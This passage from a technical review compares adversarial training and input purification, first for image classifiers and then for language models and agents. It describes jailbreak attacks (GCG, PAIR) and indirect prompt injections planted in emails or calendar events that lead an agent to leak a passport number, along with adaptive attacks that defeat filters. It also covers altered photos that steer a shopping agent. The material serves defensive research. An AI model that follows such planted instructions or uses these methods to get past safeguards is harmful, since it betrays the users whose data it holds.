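GAN-based purifiers are quick to train this way. Lin and colleagues needed 62 seconds to generate 1,000 pictures and fine-tune on them, compared with 144 minutes for a diffusion model. Li and colleagues found a less compute-intensive method for diffusion models, the adversarial diffusion bridge model (ADBM).

An ordinary diffusion model learns to recover a clean picture x from a noisy copy of it. ADBM learns to recover x from a noisy copy that also contains part of an attack δ:

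network input = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z + c · δ

As in DiffPure, z is random noise and α depends on the diffusion time. The number c controls how much of the attack remains. It starts at √α, when the whole attack is present, and falls to 0 by the end of cleaning. With DiffPure's CIFAR-10 noise schedule, about a quarter of the attack remains halfway through.

Li and colleagues find δ by running three steps of PGD through the denoiser and the frozen classifier. They hold the noise and diffusion time fixed during each training step so that computing the attack doesn't require averaging over them. They use the classification loss only to create the attack, and train the denoiser to recover the clean picture. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth as many steps as training the original diffusion model.

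They prove that the average squared distance between the purified and clean pictures is at most a constant times the training loss, so purification would be perfect if the loss were zero. Nie and colleagues' bound for DiffPure, by contrast, never falls below the size of the attack. But the training loss can't normally reach zero, because adding noise can turn two different clean pictures into the same noisy one. A low loss on the training attacks also doesn't guarantee a low loss on a new attack.

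ADBM's evaluation is stronger than AToP's, because it used the same exact-gradient attack that Li and colleagues had run on DiffPure. The DiffPure in this table is a faster version with five deterministic cleaning steps, and the last row is a network from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, tested with AutoAttack:

| Defence | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L1, 12 | L2, 1.0 |
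|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 92.5% | 42.2% | 44.3% | 60.8% |
| ADBM | 91.9% | 47.7% | 49.6% | 63.3% |
| Classifier trained on L-infinity attacks | 93.3% | 70.7% | 8.5% | 29.0% |

Training ADBM on attacks raised its score against the same kind of attack by 5.5 points. Scores vary by about 2 points between runs, so the gain is modest but probably real. ADBM still scores 23 points below the adversarially trained classifier against that kind of attack.

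When Li and colleagues generated the training attacks from the diffusion model's own loss, without using the classifier, the average gain over DiffPure across the three norms fell from 4.4 points to 1. The extra training alone therefore doesn't explain most of the improvement.

Li and colleagues also tested ADBM against black-box attacks on SVHN, where its accuracy averaged 93.2%, compared with 81.4% for an adversarially trained network. But *AMRM-Pure* lists ADBM at only 47.9% on SVHN under white-box attack, so the black-box result depends heavily on the attacker not having access to gradients.

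*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) uses a similar method. It alternates between finding attacks through a frozen classifier and training the diffusion model on those attacks after reshaping them to look more like random noise. *AMRM-Pure* lists DiffPure with this training at 55.8% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The ADBM scores in *AMRM-Pure* are identical to those that Li and colleagues published, so they aren't an independent re-test.

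### Repairing the relations between patches

AMRM-Pure is a purifier that uses a model that hides some patches of a picture and reconstructs them from the others. The model weights each visible patch by its relevance to a hidden one. Adversarial changes disturb these weights, so the model may rely on distant, unrelated patches and reconstruct the picture badly.

The purifier changes the picture to make it easier to reconstruct. If R is the reconstruction error, each step is

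x ← x − λ · sign(gradient of R at x)

and the purifier limits the total change. This basic version needs no adversarial inputs. A second version fine-tunes the reconstruction model in two stages, first attacking the purifier and classifier together and then training on the results with the classification loss, much as AToP does.

With a diffusion-based reconstruction model called MaskDiT, fine-tuning raised accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 50.6% to 62.1% at 8/255 and from 64.5% to 73.6% at an L2 budget of 1.0. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, to 93.1%. The attack had the same settings as the one on ADBM, and the results are averages over five random seeds.

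The paper claims that its fine-tuned system beats adversarial training because it scores 75.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 63.4% for an adversarially trained classifier of the same design. The fairer comparison uses the system's lower score under PGD, 62.1%, which is about equal to the classifier's 63.4%. Both scores are more than 10 points below those of the best adversarially trained networks.

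Even 62.1% may be too high. The sign function's derivative is zero everywhere except at zero, where it is undefined. If the implementation follows the published formula, the exact gradient is therefore the same as if each cleaning step did nothing, apart from the limit on the total change. BPDA makes the same approximation, and testing DiffPure with it greatly overstated DiffPure's robustness.

Like AMRM-Pure, one of the purifiers that Croce and colleagues tested cleans pictures with gradient steps. They attacked it by averaging the classifier's gradients at all the intermediate pictures, and its accuracy fell from a reported 51.0% to 3.7%. The same attack, or one that replaces the sign function with a smooth curve when computing gradients, would be a good test of AMRM-Pure.

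### Does the improvement show that attacks are necessary?

These results support the practical case for training on adversarial inputs. AToP, ADBM and AMRM-Pure all did better with such training than without it, and ADBM's gain came mostly from attacks aimed at the complete system. A model of the clean distribution evidently lacks some useful information about which changes fool the classifier.

They don't rule out other sources of that information. The basic version of AMRM-Pure, trained without adversarial inputs, scored 50.6%, about 8 points above the version of DiffPure that Li and colleagues compared with ADBM. If that score holds up, a different generative model helped more than ADBM's training on attacks did, though the comparison is rough because the two tests used different classifiers. DiffPure already had most of ADBM's robustness.

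The trained purifiers learned from adversarial inputs, so they can't be counterexamples to the claim that robustness requires training on such inputs. Only the versions without this training could be, and they are much less robust than adversarially trained classifiers at 8/255.

Training on particular attacks also weakens the argument that a purifier should work against any attack because it learned only from clean pictures. Measured accuracy hasn't suffered so far. ADBM was trained only on L-infinity attacks, but it gained 5.3 points under L1 attacks and 2.5 under L2 attacks. Lin and colleagues attribute this kind of generalisation to the random changes made before purification, which don't depend on the attack. That seems plausible for ADBM too, since it still adds DiffPure's noise to every picture.

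The L1 and L2 columns of the ADBM table also strengthen the case for purification against unfamiliar attacks. Earlier evidence compared purification with classifiers from 2021, but the newer classifier in this table also kept only 8.5% accuracy under L1 attacks and 29.0% under L2 attacks. A defender could instead train a classifier on several kinds of attack. Lin and colleagues list one from 2021, trained on L-infinity, L2 and StAdv attacks, that scored 25.7% against L-infinity, 30.5% against L2 and 40.0% against StAdv. Its lowest score is much higher than the lowest score of a classifier trained on only one of the three, but it does worse on each attack than the classifier trained specifically for that attack.

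L1 and L2 attacks are fairly similar to the L-infinity attacks that ADBM trained on, so DiffBreak's smooth changes would be a harder test of whether a purifier trained on one kind of attack works against another.

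## Which works better for language models and agents?

The systems discussed so far choose one label from a fixed list, whereas a language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. An agent is a language model that can also use tools, for example to read and send email. Tool use exposes it to prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in an email or web page and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

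Neither training on attacks nor cleaning inputs has been clearly shown to work better for language models and agents. Most studies report the attack success rate, so lower numbers are better.

### How text differs from images

Unlike colour values, tokens can't change by a tiny amount, so the gradient only indicates which replacements might help, and the attacker has to try them. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues estimate in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) that existing text attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as image attacks. In their tests, they allowed the attacker 513,000 model evaluations.

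The attacker doesn't need to keep the norm of the changes small either, because nobody inspects prompts for faint alterations. The prompt can be as long as the model's context window allows. Jain and colleagues suggest limiting the attacker's computation instead, which would give some credit to a defence that only slows attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues disagree in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), arguing that a defence offers no real security if a cluster of graphics cards can overcome it in a day.

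The clean distribution is also hard to define. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that a model that refuses a request may answer it when it is translated or put in the past tense. These prompts are ordinary sentences, so a purifier that moved inputs towards more probable text would probably change them little.

A robust image classifier keeps the same label when its input changes slightly, whereas a robust chat model should never produce harmful content, whatever the prompt. A model that refused every request would meet this standard, so a defence must also let the model answer harmless requests.

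### The first broad comparison

Jain and colleagues tested four defences on small open models. The attack, GCG, adds an optimised string of tokens to a harmful request.

Their first defence was a filter based on perplexity, which measures how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of n tokens,

log perplexity = −(1/n) · Σ log p(token i | the tokens before it)

Perplexity is almost the same score that PixelDefend used to test pictures. GCG's strings look like gibberish, so their perplexity is high. A filter that blocks high-perplexity prompts stopped at least 99% of the attacks on each of five models. It also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it scored short stretches of text separately.

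An attacker who knows about the filter can try to keep the perplexity low. For images, Carlini and Wagner easily fooled a classifier and its detector together. Doing the equivalent for text was difficult with GCG. At the strictest perplexity setting where the attack still worked, only about 20% of the strings passed the version of the filter that checks short stretches of text. With shorter strings, 32% passed.

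The second defence asked another language model to paraphrase the prompt, much as Defense-GAN replaced each picture with a generated one. These are the attack success rates, with the success rate of the plain harmful requests for comparison:

| Model | Attack, no defence | Attack, paraphrased | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

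Paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect on Vicuna and Guanaco. It couldn't make Alpaca safe, because Alpaca answered most harmful requests even without an attack. Paraphrasing also lowered the quality of answers to ordinary prompts by 10% to 15%. In a white-box example, the attacker got the paraphraser to return a chosen adversarial string unchanged.

Retokenisation, the third defence, splits words into unusual tokens, such as "studying" into "study" and "ing". It lowered the attack's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 52%, but raised the success rate of plain harmful requests from 6% to 11%. Vicuna had apparently learned to refuse such requests mainly in their usual tokenisation.

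The fourth was a rough form of adversarial training. Making one GCG string could take hours, so the group couldn't generate new attacks at every training step. Instead, they mixed in harmful prompts written by people, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time. This is only weak evidence about proper adversarial training, because the model never trained on GCG attacks.

The input defences did better than adversarial training, the reverse of the usual result for images. But Jain and colleagues attributed much of this advantage to the weakness of text attacks and warned that it might not last.

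### Voting over altered prompts

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, adapted randomized smoothing to text. They had noticed that GCG's strings are brittle, and that randomly changing a tenth of the characters could reduce their success rate to below 1%. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and randomly change a small share of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
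3. Check whether more than half of the answers are harmful.
4. Return one of the answers from the majority.

As with votes over denoised pictures, this helps when most altered copies produce safe answers and makes things worse when most don't.

Robey and colleagues calculate how often a copy will be safe by assuming that an attack fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. An attacker can look for a prompt that doesn't meet this assumption, so their guarantee is much weaker than Cohen and colleagues' guarantee for images, which covers every change up to a given size.

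In tests, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2 to below 1% on both. But it only halved the success rate of PAIR, an attack that writes readable prompts, on Vicuna and GPT-4, probably because a few typing errors don't change what a readable sentence means.

The SmoothLLM paper also tests an adaptive attack, which was no stronger than the ordinary one. But the attack targeted a differentiable substitute for SmoothLLM, so it may have failed because the substitute was a poor match.

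Altering the prompt also hurts ordinary use. When the defense used 20 copies of the prompt and changed 5% of the characters in each, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. A variant uses the altered copies only to vote on whether the prompt is safe, and if the prompt passes, the model answers the original version. This variant did as well as the undefended model on a test of following instructions.

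Later versions change the kind of noise. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) uses rewordings that keep the meaning instead of random character changes. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) adds noise to the numbers that represent each token. It also points out that most related defences need a second language model, which may itself need defending. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) offers a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences and reports success against adaptive attacks. These claims come from the defences' designers.

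### Adversarial training without searching for text

Newer methods avoid the slow search over tokens. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then computes more lists, called activations, in each layer. These numbers can change by small amounts, so gradient attacks work on them much as they do on pixels.

Continuous adversarial training attacks the embeddings. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) attacks the activations, using PGD with an L2 limit. Both methods then train the model to behave safely under these attacks. The altered embeddings or activations needn't correspond to any real text.

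Hu and colleagues found that these methods stop GCG but miss many natural prompts. They call their own method distributional adversarial training (DAT). It starts with a harmful answer y and uses a diffusion language model to sample prompts x from

p(x | y)

These are prompts that could plausibly have led to that answer. DAT keeps the most effective ones and runs continuous adversarial training on them. The text generator supplies extra training data, as image generators do for image classifiers.

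The table shows results for Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. MixAT is an earlier method that trains on both text and embedding attacks. The "any attack" column counts a harmful request as a success if at least one of five attacks worked. The last column is the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model answered, so higher is better there:

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Diffusion-written prompts | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
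|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 30% | 98% | 100% | 66% |
| Continuous | 4% | 13% | 88% | 88% | 46% |
| Latent | 9% | 15% | 94% | 94% | 44% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 77% | 77% | 46% |
| DAT | 8% | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46% |

DAT's overall success rate was less than half of MixAT's. The gap was wider on the larger Qwen2.5 model, with 18% for DAT and 75% for MixAT. All four methods made Llama 3 refuse harmless requests much more often, although DAT did not change the model's score on a test of general knowledge.

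DAT's lead comes almost entirely from the diffusion-written prompts, the same type of prompt used in its training. The test used a different set of harmful requests, so the lead isn't simply due to memorisation, but the other methods weren't trained on this type of prompt. Across the other four attacks, the highest attack success rate was 8% against DAT and 4% against MixAT.

A model trained on the diffusion-written prompts without attacks on its embeddings resisted 77% of such prompts, but an attack that tries many random variations of a request still succeeded against it 88% of the time. When Hu and colleagues trained on the 16 least effective prompts for each harmful behaviour instead of the 16 most effective, the share of diffusion-written attacks that the model resisted fell from 78% to 39%.

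### Both kinds of defence on one agent

Google DeepMind tested both approaches on its Gemini models. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the agent has a conversation that contains private information, such as a passport number. The user then asks it to summarise an email or calendar event in which an attacker has planted instructions. The attack succeeds only if the agent uses a tool to pass on the correct information. Each planted text also has to work on conversations the attacker hasn't seen.

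In every scenario, at least one of three automated attacks succeeded more than 70% of the time against an undefended version of Gemini 2.0. The team then tried eight defences that don't change the model's weights. Four modify the prompt, and the other four try to flag attacks.

Paraphrasing helped only slightly, even against attacks that weren't designed to evade it. With a perplexity filter set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of the three attacks write fluent text, which a perplexity filter is unlikely to flag. Both defences had worked much better in Jain and colleagues' tests against GCG, which produces gibberish.

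The team next designed attacks against each defence. These did at least as well as the earlier attacks in 16 of 24 combinations. They did worse in the other eight, perhaps because the defended model gave the search a noisy signal. The team compares this to obfuscated gradients, because the earlier attacks showed that successful inputs still existed.

One simple defence that did well adds a warning after the untrusted text, telling the model not to reveal private information. It needs no training and changes only the input, though it doesn't clean the untrusted text.

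For Gemini 2.5, the team generated thousands of successful injections in varied scenarios and paired each with a safe reply. They produced those replies with the help of the warning, then fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The next table gives success rates for stealing a passport number. Gemini 2.5 had no added defence, and its fine-tuning data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. TAP and Actor-Critic write fluent text, while Beam Search adds random tokens:

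| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor-Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell by 47 points. Fine-tuning seems to have worked best against gibberish and worst against fluent instructions involving an unfamiliar tool. The two models differ in other ways, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The team thinks Gemini 2.5's greater general ability probably made the fluent attacks harder to stop.

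Results from older attacks would have been misleading. On 1,799 prompts containing attacks designed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%.

The team also combined fine-tuning with the warning. These are the results for TAP in the calendar scenario, with the attack adapted to the warning on Gemini 2.0:

| Model | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 100% | 10.8% |
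| Gemini 2.5, fine-tuned | 94.6% | 6.2% |

The combination did best, but the warning accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The warning would also hinder a user who wants the agent to share private information with someone they trust, and it doesn't address attacks with other goals, such as deleting a file.

### Filters that learn from attacks

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 recent defences, including models trained on attacks and filters that screen inputs. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of these defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

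The trained models included Meta SecAlign, which learns from examples of prompt injection to keep to the user's task. Nasr and colleagues compare such models with image classifiers trained on a fixed set of attacks, and argue that models have to be trained on new attacks generated against them as they learn. Continuous adversarial training and DAT generate such attacks, at least for embeddings, but neither was among the 12 defences in the study. The study used different tests for different defences, so its results don't show whether training works better than filtering.

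Many filters are hard to place on either side of that comparison. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers screen a language model's inputs, but they are trained on generated attacks. At least three of the filters in Nasr and colleagues' study were also trained on known attacks. Another, Data Sentinel, used a min-max objective, as adversarial training does. Like image purifiers trained on attacks, these defences leave the main model unchanged but still depend on adversarial inputs.

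Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful as one part of a defence, because they are easy to add and stop less sophisticated attackers.

### Cleaning the images that agents see

Some agents read screenshots, so an attacker can alter a picture on a web page instead of the text. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers for an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles images and text. The agent sees a shop page with five products and has to pick the one its user asked for. The attacker changes each colour value in a wrong product's photo by up to 64 levels, eight times the usual limit for CIFAR-10. People can see the change but still recognise the product.

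The group designed some of these attacks to survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to pictures. The attacks made the undefended agent choose the attacker's product on 43 of 60 pages.

The next table gives accuracy under attack, so higher is better, with 95% intervals in brackets. DC-4 is a four-step version of a diffusion purifier called Divide-and-Conquer, which adds more noise in a region chosen from the agent's own activations. DC-4+ uses more noise in the rest of the picture. SSNI and DiffCAP estimate from each input how much noise to add:

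| Defence | Attacker knows the defence | Attacker doesn't know the defence | Pages tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| DC-4+ | 80.8% (70.8–90.0) | 89.2% (81.7–95.8) | 60 |
| DC-4 | 57.5% (45.0–70.0) | 87.5% (79.2–94.2) | 60 |
| Diffusion with one fixed noise level | 50.8% (38.3–63.3) | 85.0% (75.0–93.3) | 60 |
| SSNI | 30.0% (10.0–50.0) | 45.0% (25.0–65.0) | 20 |
| Random noise | 12.1% (5.0–20.0) | 39.6% (28.3–51.3) | 60 |
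| DiffCAP | 10.0% (0.0–25.0) | 25.0% (10.0–45.0) | 20 |
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 8.3% (1.7–16.7) | 40.0% (28.3–51.7) | 60 |

JPEG compression gave weak protection against an attacker who didn't know about it, and most of the remaining accuracy disappeared against one who did. This matches what Athalye and colleagues found for image classifiers. On clean pages, JPEG compression and DC-4 each lowered the agent's accuracy by 3 points, so DC-4 scored much higher under attack without losing more accuracy on clean pages. DC-4+ lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points.

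The diffusion purifiers' scores against an attacker who knows the defence are upper bounds. The attack used exact gradients, a clear improvement on many earlier tests, but it ran for only 60 steps and averaged over two random runs at each step, far fewer than Li and colleagues used against DiffPure. Continuing the attack on 20 pages lowered accuracy by another 15 points with the fixed noise level and by 2.5 points with DC-4.

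A second check gives some reason to doubt DC-4's robustness. On ten pages, raising the attacker's budget from 8 to 24 levels didn't make the attack more successful, which is one of the warning signs of obfuscated gradients. A budget of 128 levels reduced accuracy from 70% to 30%. Ten pages are too few to tell whether DC-4 has this problem, and nobody has yet reported an independent attack on DC-4+, the strongest purifier in the table. The study also didn't include an adversarially trained agent, so it can't show whether purification works better than adversarial training.

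Estimating where and how much to clean didn't help on the shop pages. Removing DC-4's special region hardly changed its accuracy when the attacker didn't know about the defence. A fixed noise level was 18 points more robust than SSNI at the same clean accuracy. SSNI barely increased its noise on the altered photos because they looked so much like ordinary content.

Agents also need to read small text, which a purifier can destroy. Diffusion purifiers often shrink a picture to 256 by 256 pixels before cleaning it. On 250 questions about text in photographs, Divide-and-Conquer lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points (29.5 to 42.0) when it shrank the pictures this way. DC-4 instead cleaned each picture in overlapping tiles at its original size, and with a vote over 20 runs it lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points (0.5 to 7.6).
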